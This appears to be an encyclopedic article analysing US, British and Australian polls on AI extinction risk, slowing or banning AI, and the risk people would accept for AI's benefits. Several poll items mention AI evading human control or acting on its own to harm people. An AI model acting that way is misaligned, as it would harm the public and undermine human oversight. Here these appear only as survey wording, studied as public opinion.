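# Public polling on accepting AI extinction risk in exchange for benefits

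## What these polls measure, and how likely people think an AI disaster is

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI leads to the death of every human. Companies are building AI systems that some of their own researchers say could cause this, and they justify the work partly by its expected benefits. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent people in AI research and industry signed it. Pollsters have since asked the public about the danger many times, mostly in the United States, but they have rarely asked whether people would accept some chance of extinction in exchange for AI's possible benefits.

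### Four different answers

Polls on AI risk measure four things that are easy to confuse. Worry is how concerned people are. Estimated likelihood is how probable they think a disaster is. Preferred pace is whether they want AI development to speed up, slow down or stop, which was the subject of a Politico poll in September 2026. The accepted trade-off is whether they would take a stated risk for a stated benefit, which an Australian survey has measured directly.

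Imagine a woman whose son has an incurable disease. She tells pollsters that AI worries her, that she puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and that she would like the companies to slow down. She may still accept that 10% risk in exchange for a good chance of a cure. Now suppose her son is healthy, she expects little from AI, and she puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%. She may refuse, because she thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of everybody dying is far too great a risk to take for better software.

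The usual poll questions don't measure the highest extinction risk a respondent would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. In a simple expected-value model, let *p* be the probability she assigns to extinction, *B* the value she places on the benefits and *L* the loss she attaches to extinction. She accepts the risk if (1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, which is the same as *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*). Asking how likely extinction is measures *p* but not the right-hand side, which is her limit. A respondent who puts the risk at 10% would accept it if her limit were 20%, while one who puts it at 0.1% would refuse if her limit were 0.01%. Questions about the pace of development don't settle whether she would accept the risk either, since she may want a slowdown so that the risk is smaller by the time she accepts it. Some people don't weigh risk against benefit at all, and would reject any *p* above zero because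 they believe nobody may impose such a risk on others, whatever the benefit.

Worry is the hardest of the four to interpret. Rethink Priorities, a US research group, pointed out in April 2023 that people asked how "concerned" they are about AI ending the human race could be reporting how probable they find it, how bad they think it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture of these.

### How pollsters choose and count respondents

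In a probability sample, each member of the population has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center recruits a standing panel from randomly drawn US home addresses, which gives nearly all adults a chance of taking part (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take online surveys. The polling company YouGov (2025) used such a panel to survey 1,128 US citizens in August 2025.

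Weighting corrects part of the difference between a sample and the population. If too few young men answer, each one who does counts for more. YouGov's weights in that survey ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one person's answers could count almost a hundred times as much as another's. Weighting can correct for traits the pollster knows about, such as age, education and past vote, but not for whatever makes some people sign up for surveys.

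The margin of error is how far chance alone is likely to move a result. For a simple random sample of 1,128 people and an answer near 50%, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,128), or about 2.9 percentage points either way. Uneven weights widen it. YouGov's weights had a standard deviation of 0.851 around a mean of 1, which multiplies the margin by √(1 + 0.851²), or roughly 1.31, giving the 3.8 points the company published. The margin doesn't account for bad wording or a skewed panel, and either can distort a result more than chance does. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an example in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed in an opt-in poll that the Holocaust is a myth, against 3% when Pew put the same question to its random panel. Much of the polling on AI and extinction comes from opt-in panels.

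Who pays for a poll also matters, mainly because the sponsor chooses the questions. Pew calls itself nonpartisan and nonadvocacy and takes no policy positions. Universities run some of the other surveys, and YouGov is a commercial firm. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) and the Future of Life Institute campaign for limits on AI and commission polls about it. Rethink Priorities is harder to classify. It describes itself as an independent, non-partisan think tank, but it works closely with foundations and non-profits, and it discusses in its reports what the findings mean for advocacy on AI risk.

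The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that two-thirds of adults see a 61% or greater chance that advanced AI will cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards. The figure may be sound, but it assumes the safeguards are missing, and significant harm can fall far short of extinction.

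Some people also have no settled view. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds. Pew therefore often offers "not sure" as an answer, and on some questions around a fifth of respondents choose it. A poll without that option records many of them as having an opinion.

### Worry about AI in general

Pew has the longest series. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results up to June 2026:

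| Year | Mainly concerned (%) | Mainly excited (%) | Both equally (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 18 | 45 |
| 2022 | 38 | 15 | 46 |
| 2023 | 52 | 10 | 36 |
| 2024 | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| 2025 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| 2026 | 52 | 9 | 37 |

Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023. The overall share has stayed flat since then because opposite changes in two age groups cancelled out. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%.

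The question is about daily life, and concern about jobs probably explains many of the answers. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Pew's "more concerned than excited" category can include both people who have never thought about extinction and people for whom it is the main worry.

Roser compared Pew's latest result with surveys by Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, all of them probability samples, and in every one more Americans were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap varies widely, and it depends heavily on the format of the question. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% were positive. Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good while 55% said more harm. Negative answers therefore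 outnumber positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey and by about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* falls in between, with 42% expecting negative effects on the country over the next decade and 17% expecting positive ones.

The trend also depends on the question. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that attitudes in Gallup's surveys with Bentley University improved for two years, then worsened in 2026, when nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Pew's series doesn't show this improvement and reversal.

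Americans are uneasy about AI, but in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about it than negative (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). An American majority on any of these questions is therefore weak evidence of what people elsewhere would say.

American AI researchers don't share it either. In 2024 Pew asked the same questions of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. McClain and colleagues found that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. The expert figures are unweighted, because nobody knows the true make-up of the profession, and they represent only the experts who replied. Still, the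 gaps of 36 and 39 points are large enough that they would remain even with a good deal of error.

The public expects to gain much less from AI than experts do, and this is the part of the comparison most relevant to the trade-off. Only 24% of the public thought AI more likely to benefit than to harm them personally, while 43% expected harm and 33% were unsure. Among experts, 76% expected to benefit. The public was most hopeful about medical care, but even there only 44% foresaw a positive effect, compared with 84% of experts. *B* in the inequality above therefore seems small for much of the public, which would lower the risk they are willing to run. This is an inference, since Pew did not ask what risks people would accept.

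### Putting a number on extinction

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It recruited them through Prolific, an online pool of volunteers, and used a statistical model to estimate how the whole US adult population would answer. The estimated mean was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would say exactly zero.

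The mean, median and most common answer can differ this much when a minority gives very high numbers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 67 and 90%. Their mean is 26%, their median is 15% and their most common answer is 1%. Without the last two people, the mean drops to about 13%. The headline "Americans see a 26% chance of extinction" would be arithmetically correct for this group but would describe hardly anyone in it. Rethink Priorities warned against using the average for this reason and recommended showing the whole distribution. It also doubted that respondents firmly grasped what different probabilities imply, and it expected answers to shift with the wording and the options offered.

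Rethink Priorities' own survey from two months earlier, in April 2023, supports this. It offered verbal answers instead of numbers, and estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". The numerical survey asked about extinction "by 2100", a longer horizon, which explains some of the gap. But someone who would type 5% or even 15% into a box may reasonably describe the same belief as "only slightly likely". The public looks unconcerned on the verbal scale but alarmed when the numerical answers are averaged.

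YouGov found a higher figure in the same month, with 44% saying AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. Its question set no time limit, so it covered very distant disasters, and "somewhat likely" is easier to agree to than "moderately likely". In two polls with different preceding questions, YouGov found the same share, 46%, very or somewhat concerned, so question order seems to have mattered little.

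In the same poll, 43% said they were concerned about the human race ending before any cause was mentioned, and 46% then said they were concerned about it ending through AI. This is odd, because extinction by AI cannot be more likely than extinction by any cause. YouGov's explanation is that naming a specific cause makes people more willing to say they are concerned. If so, every poll that names AI somewhat inflates the level of concern.

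### What people say without a prompt

One remedy is to ask about extinction without mentioning AI. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain in the summer of 2024 to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They sorted the replies into categories with the help of a language model and checked the sorting by hand. After weighting, they estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroids.

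When YouGov gave the British public a list to choose from in 2023, about 17% picked AI. The list had the opposite effect on climate change, which 38% picked from the list and 58% named in the free answers. Elsey and Moss suggest two possible explanations for why more people choose AI when prompted. People may not think of it unaided but find it plausible once they see it, or they may think of it but fear looking silly. If the second is right, unprompted questions understate belief in the risk. Their survey cannot separate the two, and naming a threat does not show how likely the person thinks it is. When YouGov offered Americans a similar list in August 2025 and let them choose up to three causes, 16% chose robots or AI and 55% chose nuclear war.

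Salience, or how much people think about an issue unprompted, was also low in the American data. Rethink Priorities estimated in April 2023 that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and that 4% considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction. Even so, 59% agreed in June with the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

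### The more recent polls

Later surveys show larger numbers. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 US adults that October, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports that 53% called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". Of the same respondents, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Since those shares add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample must have said both. "Somewhat likely" evidently covers anything a respondent can picture happening, so it would be a mistake to read the 53% as a majority who expect to be wiped out.

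Hopes and fears about AI also overlap. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 60% thought AI likely to help with problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change, so at least 13% thought it likely both to help in this way and to destroy humanity. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that majorities regarded the benefits of expert-level and superhuman AI as good reasons to develop it and the risks as good reasons not to. It is hardest to predict how people who hold both views would answer a trade-off question.

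The highest figure dates from September 2026, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers, which makes this a better sample than most extinction polls have had. Concern may well have grown since 2023, when YouGov's figure was 46%, but the questions differ too much to measure by how much. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about systems that could potentially threaten survival, which is a much weaker claim.

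The result is also a measure of worry, but Roser, after quoting the question in full, concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Many of them surely do, if a risk means any chance above zero, but Quinnipiac did not ask how large they think the chance is. It did ask which danger concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so themselves.

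## Support for slowing, pausing or banning advanced AI

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly found that most Americans want AI development to slow down. People can give that answer whether or not they would accept some risk of extinction.

People who accept very different levels of extinction risk can both support slowing AI. Suppose that building advanced AI today carries a 5% risk of extinction, and that waiting a few years would cut the risk to 3% but lose a tenth of the benefits. Anna values the benefits at 10 and the loss from extinction at 90, so the highest risk she would accept is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. Building now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 to her, and waiting is worth 0.97 × 9 − 0.03 × 90 = 6.03. She therefore supports a slowdown, though she would accept the 5% risk if the only other choice were no advanced AI. Ben values the benefits at 1 and the loss at 99, so his limit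 is 1%. He would rather nobody built it at either level of risk, but he also supports a slowdown because waiting is less bad for him than building now (about −2.1 against −4).

Questions about the pace of AI development show whether people are content with its present course, but not why. Someone who fears losing her job has as much reason to answer "too fast" as someone who fears extinction.

### Opinion in 2018

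The usual baseline is a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, well before ChatGPT. In *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked whether people supported developing machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human. They found that 31% supported it, 27% opposed it, 29% were neutral and 12% didn't know.

The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028. Asked about the long-run effect on humanity, 34% expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that covered possible human extinction. Respondents who expected better outcomes tended to support the technology more (a correlation of 0.69). Only 27% opposed it, so at least 7% of the sample expected harm without opposing the technology.

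The question had no option for going slowly or for waiting until the technology was safe. Later pollsters offered both, so the 27% can't be the first point of a trend.

### The AI Policy Institute's early polls

In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the newly founded AI Policy Institute. According to the institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 72% preferred slowing down AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. Axios gave the same numbers in *Exclusive poll*, while TIME later printed 82% for slowing down, probably by mistake. The institute mentions no option to keep the current pace in its summary. If voters could choose only between slowing down and speeding up, anyone slightly uneasy would have leaned towards slowing down.

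The institute said that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would fill that role. Its director, Daniel Colson, said that society needs to choose "what risks we are willing to endure" for the sake of technological progress. The release reports findings on worry, trust, regulation and the pace of AI development, but none from asking voters about that trade-off.

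The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of December 2023, with 1,222 respondents, shows how a ratio can make support look stronger than it is. The institute announced that Americans supported the European Union's AI Act "by nearly a 4:1 margin", but 48% were in favour, 13% were against and 39% took neither side. It also used a ratio for the result on speed, reporting that respondents agreed by two to one that government should make sure companies don't go too fast. Support was higher for a more drastic measure, an emergency capacity to shut down the riskiest AI research, which 64% favoured and 16% opposed.

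TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans in the institute's polling thought US policy should seek to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. Someone who would welcome superhuman AI in 2060 could still agree with this, because it only opposes getting there quickly.

In June 2024 the institute asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and racing to make the United States the first country with extremely powerful AI. Seventy-five percent of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach. The institute had described it as a way to prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so support for it partly reflected opposition to terrorism. The margin was much smaller on another question in the same survey, where half of voters wanted the United States to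 use its lead to impose safety restrictions and testing so that no country could build a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and outpace China.

### Asking about the same pause in different words

In April 2023, two pollsters tested whether the majorities for caution came from loaded wording and would disappear with neutral wording. By then, more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on some large AI systems.

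YouGov had already asked 20,810 adults about the pause, in a question that mentioned the letter and its supporters' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". To check whether citing only supporters had influenced the answers, it then surveyed 1,000 adult citizens and randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the question: one with no arguments, the original wording, or the original wording plus critics' claims that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

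Three days after that survey closed, Rethink Priorities gave 2,444 adults its own version. Elsey and Moss (2023) explain in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* that they referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000 to put less pressure on respondents. They also added that other technology leaders disagreed. The last column of the table excludes respondents who were neutral or unsure.

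| Survey and wording | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Neutral or unsure (%) | Support among those taking a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, large first poll: letter and its fears | 69 | 13 | 18 | 84 |
| YouGov, second poll: no arguments | 57 | 22 | 21 | 72 |
| YouGov, second poll: letter and its fears | 61 | 19 | 20 | 76 |
| YouGov, second poll: letter and its critics | 60 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Elsey and Moss: some leaders for, others against | 51 | 25 | 24 | 67 |

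Results for the three versions in YouGov's second poll differ by at most four points. Each version went to about 333 people, and chance alone can produce a seven-point gap between groups that small. Adding the critics' case made no detectable difference.

The largest gap within YouGov's own results is between two polls with identical wording, taken weeks apart. Support fell from 69% to 61%, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. The first poll came shortly after the letter, when it was in the news. In the second, the question about a pause followed a series of questions about human extinction, which should have raised support if they had any effect.

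Rethink Priorities' figure is nine points below YouGov's result for the version with critics. The Rethink Priorities poll's softer wording may explain the gap, but it also drew on a different pool of volunteers and offered a neutral answer. Supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one, so one-sided questions do not fully explain the preference for a pause.

The test is limited because everyone was asked about the same six-month pause, with no stated cost, and few had probably thought about it before. Elsey and Moss warned that on such an unfamiliar subject they might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. Support for a pause also doesn't imply a low opinion of AI. In their survey, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 25% opposed the pause, so at least 23% expected a net benefit and did not oppose pausing.

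### Changing the alternatives

Support for stopping AI shifts much more when pollsters change the alternatives. The clearest evidence comes from a survey of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute ran on opt-in panels in June 2026. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of three forced-choice questions about the same three policies.

Under "no regulation", the law would place no requirements on AI systems, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures into their most advanced models, including measures to prevent people from using AI to make bioweapons and to prevent AI from evading human control. The "ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until further research had proved them safe.

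| Pair offered | Chose the first (%) | Chose the second (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 19 |

The same ban got 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was guardrails, so at least 42% of voters must have switched away from it. The AI Policy Institute never offered all three policies together, but voters with consistent preferences would choose the ban from the full list only if they also preferred it to guardrails, so it would get about 21% at most. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that the 63% were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were calling for prohibition, and the results support this.

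Responses on local data centres shifted in a similar way. A ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but by 38% when the alternative came with guardrails, although the ban was worded identically in both cases.

The AI Policy Institute favours guardrails, and its description of them in the poll assumes that they work. A voter who takes the description at face value is choosing between a ban and more powerful AI that cannot escape human control, and hardly anyone would choose the ban. Yet the institute itself notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. The 66% therefore measures how many people prefer successful regulation to a ban, not how many would prefer regulation that might fail.

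In another item in the survey, however, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". This too is a conditional ban, and at least 48% of voters agreed with it while choosing guardrails over the ban on systems more powerful than today's. Some of them probably hold the coherent position that AI may improve but must stop short of superhuman ability until somebody can control it. Others may have agreed because the statement sounded sensible and came without an alternative or an opposing argument.

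CBS News, which has no policy to promote, found the same general result in *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026). Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

### A pause until AI is proven safe

In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). The institute had also published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems.

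Respondents rated each approach separately and could support more than one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development got 73%, which means that at least 37% supported both continuing slowly and stopping immediately. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's full report on the survey, shows a similar overlap among people who work in AI or machine learning. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. When people rate proposals separately, high support for one is weak evidence of what they would choose if they could have only one.

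A different question required people to choose between options, and 64% again favored caution. That figure combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the roughly 34% who would allow it once there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, 17% said never and 40% preferred to wait. Expert-level AI is similar to what Zhang and Dafoe described in 2018, when 27% were opposed. The public had become more worried about AI since then, but fewer people rejected it outright here, presumably because those who wanted conditions could now choose that option.

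These respondents knew more about AI's potential benefits and risks than most people polled on AI. They read that proponents of superhuman AI expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks", and they rated specific examples. Among them, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 66% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

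Even so, the survey didn't define "proven safe". Someone who would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction and someone who would accept none can both support a pause until AI is proven safe. The question doesn't measure the risk at which each would let development resume, which is the trade-off they would accept.

### Autumn 2026

The best recent sample on the pace of AI development comes from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% chose "too slow". Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*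 (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

Other pollsters had similar results earlier in the year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a "too fast" share of 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. In Pew's poll, 16% were not sure and 21% thought the pace was right or too slow, compared with 35% in the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone gave an opinion. The "too fast" share was nearly the same in those two polls, so it doesn't seem to depend on undecided people picking the most cautious answer.

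Extinction is only one reason for these answers. About eight in ten respondents in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that he was mainly concerned about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own.

Politico's poll, which the London firm Public First conducted online among 2,064 adults in mid-September, came closer to a trade-off question because it gave a reason for each option. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48% thought AI "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. In 2023, 60% of YouGov's respondents supported a pause after they too had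 heard about enormous benefits. That pause would have lasted six months, whereas a pause because AI is already good enough has no obvious end.

In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, including 17% who called it "almost certain", but only 48% wanted a pause. At least 15% therefore saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them may have judged the benefits worth the risk, while others may have been undecided or doubted that a pause would help.

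### Falling behind China

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that it would let China take the lead. America's New Majority Project, which publishes its polls with advice on how to use them, found that a plurality of respondents thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. It concluded that this threat can soften support for restrictions, but that only a minority still favored rapid development.

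Large majorities choose caution when pollsters ask people to weigh it directly against racing other countries to develop AI. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The AI Policy Institute got a similar result in 2024 when it asked about a "careful controlled approach", and Fox News is not campaigning for AI regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half considered competition with China highly important, far fewer than said the same of human control.

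Many voters want both safety reviews and an American strategic advantage in AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 71% of respondents ranked keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage above giving developers freedom to innovate. Asked to choose whether government should focus on safety reviews or on helping American companies develop AI quickly to stay ahead of foreign competitors, 69% chose safety reviews and 19% chose helping companies. At least 40% of respondents gave both majority answers.

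In the four surveys that asked only about speed, a steady majority of 63% to 72% wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast, and no more than 8% took the opposite view. Support for a full stop varied with the alternative offered. It was 21% when voters could choose guardrails instead, 48% when the alternative was to continue for the sake of the benefits, and 63% when the alternative was no regulation. Support for a ban therefore depends on whether Americans believe that guardrails can keep advanced AI under control.

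## Asking directly what risk people would accept for AI's benefits

Very few surveys have asked people how much risk they would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. Researchers usually ask about the parts of this trade-off separately. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents used a slider to estimate the chance of extinction from AI, then answered a separate question about whether to speed AI up, keep its pace, slow it down or pause it. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated possible outcomes for risk and benefit on separate scales, but they did not have to accept a risk to get a benefit.

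In 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland asked 933 Australians whether they would accept a specific numerical risk from AI in exchange for named benefits. Their Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) appears to be the only survey so far to include such a question.

### The Australian results

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half of the respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. 80% supported delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.

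The margin of error for 933 people is about three points, so the share who refused could be slightly above or below half. Noetel doesn't break down the other half, which may include people whose limit is exactly 1%, people who would accept 20% and people who weren't sure.

Noetel also doesn't define "catastrophic risk", and researchers use the term for disasters of very different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses it for the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert study that Noetel also worked on, sets the threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A 1% chance of a million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million. Turning down 20 more years of life for everyone to avoid the first risk would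 be far more cautious than turning it down to avoid the second.

Respondents also had to assume a level of risk that many of them probably doubted. In October 2025, 25% of Australians told the pollster Roy Morgan that AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years (*Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves*, 2025). Most people asked to weigh a 5% risk may therefore have been considering a higher risk than they believe exists.

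### As safe as flying

In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, and cites forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 2% and 12% by 2100. These risks cover different lengths of time, a few hours for a flight and about 75 years for the forecasts. To face a 1% risk of dying in a crash, a passenger would have to take 300,000 flights, or 11 a day for 75 years.

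Noetel's claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying seems to avoid this problem. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000. This roughly matches Noetel's image of five full Dreamliners crashing every day, so the multiple appears to compare expected deaths per year, which is fair.

It is much less clear that respondents wanted the standard this implies. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, keeping expected deaths to 150 a year would allow a risk of about 1 in 700,000 by 2100. A 1% risk is about 7,000 times greater, yet half of the sample did not rule it out. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% wanted aviation-level safety and did not rule out the 1% risk.

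These people weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. The question about the aviation standard didn't ask them to give anything up, and hardly anyone would ask for AI to be less safe than a plane. Some may have pictured a chatbot or a self-driving car, or thought of inspections and crash investigations instead of a death rate. The other question offered two enormous benefits in return for the risk. The 94% figure measures support for safety without a trade-off, so it is a poor guide to the risk people would accept.

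### What refusing a 1% risk could mean

Suppose someone has 40 years left and cares only about how long she lives, and that AI would either kill everyone immediately or give her 20 extra years. She should accept a risk *p* of catastrophe if (1 − *p*) × 60 > 40, which is true for any risk below one in three. At a 1% risk, she can expect 59.4 years instead of 40.

She would refuse a 1% risk only if she valued the extra 20 years at less than five months of her present life. Impatience is an unlikely reason, even though the extra years come last. At a discount rate of 5% a year, she should still accept a risk of up to about 9%, and only a rate above 11% would lower her limit to 1%. Doubt about the benefit would be enough only if she saw less than a 2% chance of getting the extra years.

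Caring about other people changes the answer less than one might expect. If everyone alive has 40 years left and would gain 20, the highest acceptable risk for all of them together is still one in three. Future people who would live to 100 instead of 80 would lose more from extinction, but counting only their years of life, the highest acceptable risk is 20%.

Refusal makes more sense if she thinks the benefits could come later at a lower risk. If she could wait 10 years and then get the same 20 extra years at a risk of 0.5%, she could expect 10 + 0.995 × 50 = 59.75 years, slightly more than if she accepted the 1% risk now. She may also suspect that the real risk is well above 1%. Only 23% of SARA's respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

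Or she may object to anyone imposing such a risk on her. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics and estimates of benefits to work out what risks society had accepted in practice. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electric power. If that ratio held for AI, someone who would choose a one-in-three risk for herself would tolerate only about a 1-in-3,000 risk when a company made the choice for her, so it would be unsurprising if she refused 1%.

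Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues replied in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) that past behaviour is a doubtful guide to what risks people find acceptable, so they asked people directly. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, judged 30 activities and technologies. They considered most current risks too high, so they did not necessarily approve of the risks society lived with. They did allow higher risks where they saw greater benefits. The study considered nine characteristics of risks, including whether a risk was voluntary, how new it was, how much control people had over it, how much they dreaded it and whether it killed many people at once. All of these count against accepting a risk of extinction from AI, so Starr's explanation may give too much weight to consent alone.

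*Support for AI Development* (2024) found that people who said they were more willing to take risks also supported developing AI more, by about 0.2 points of agreement for each step on an 11-point scale of risk-taking. Some of SARA's refusers may simply dislike taking risks of any kind.

### Counting the lives lost to a delay

If AI is delayed, people it might have saved will die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the decision to that of a heart patient who can have a dangerous operation now or live with a smaller daily risk that adds up, though the patient is deciding only for himself.

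Cutting the risk of extinction from 5% to 0.5% would save an expected 360 million lives (0.045 × 8 billion). About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years. If a 10-year delay achieved that cut, it would lose more lives than it saved only if AI would otherwise have prevented more than 60% of those deaths. To do that, AI would have to start preventing deaths almost immediately, including deaths from old age.

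The delay looks even better when measured in years of life. Suppose each victim of a catastrophe would lose 40 years, and AI would have given each person who died during the delay another 20. The delay then saves 14.4 billion years of life and loses at most 12 billion, which assumes AI would have saved everyone who died during it. But if AI could make everyone's life extremely long, someone who died during the delay would lose about as many years as a victim of the catastrophe, and the threshold would return to about 60%.

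Majority support for a 50-year delay is harder to justify this way. At the current rate, 3 billion people would die during those years. If AI could prevent just 12% of those deaths, the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Few Australians over 40 would live to see the benefits. Supporters may care a great deal about later generations, may not want advanced AI at all, or may have treated 10 and 50 years as much the same.

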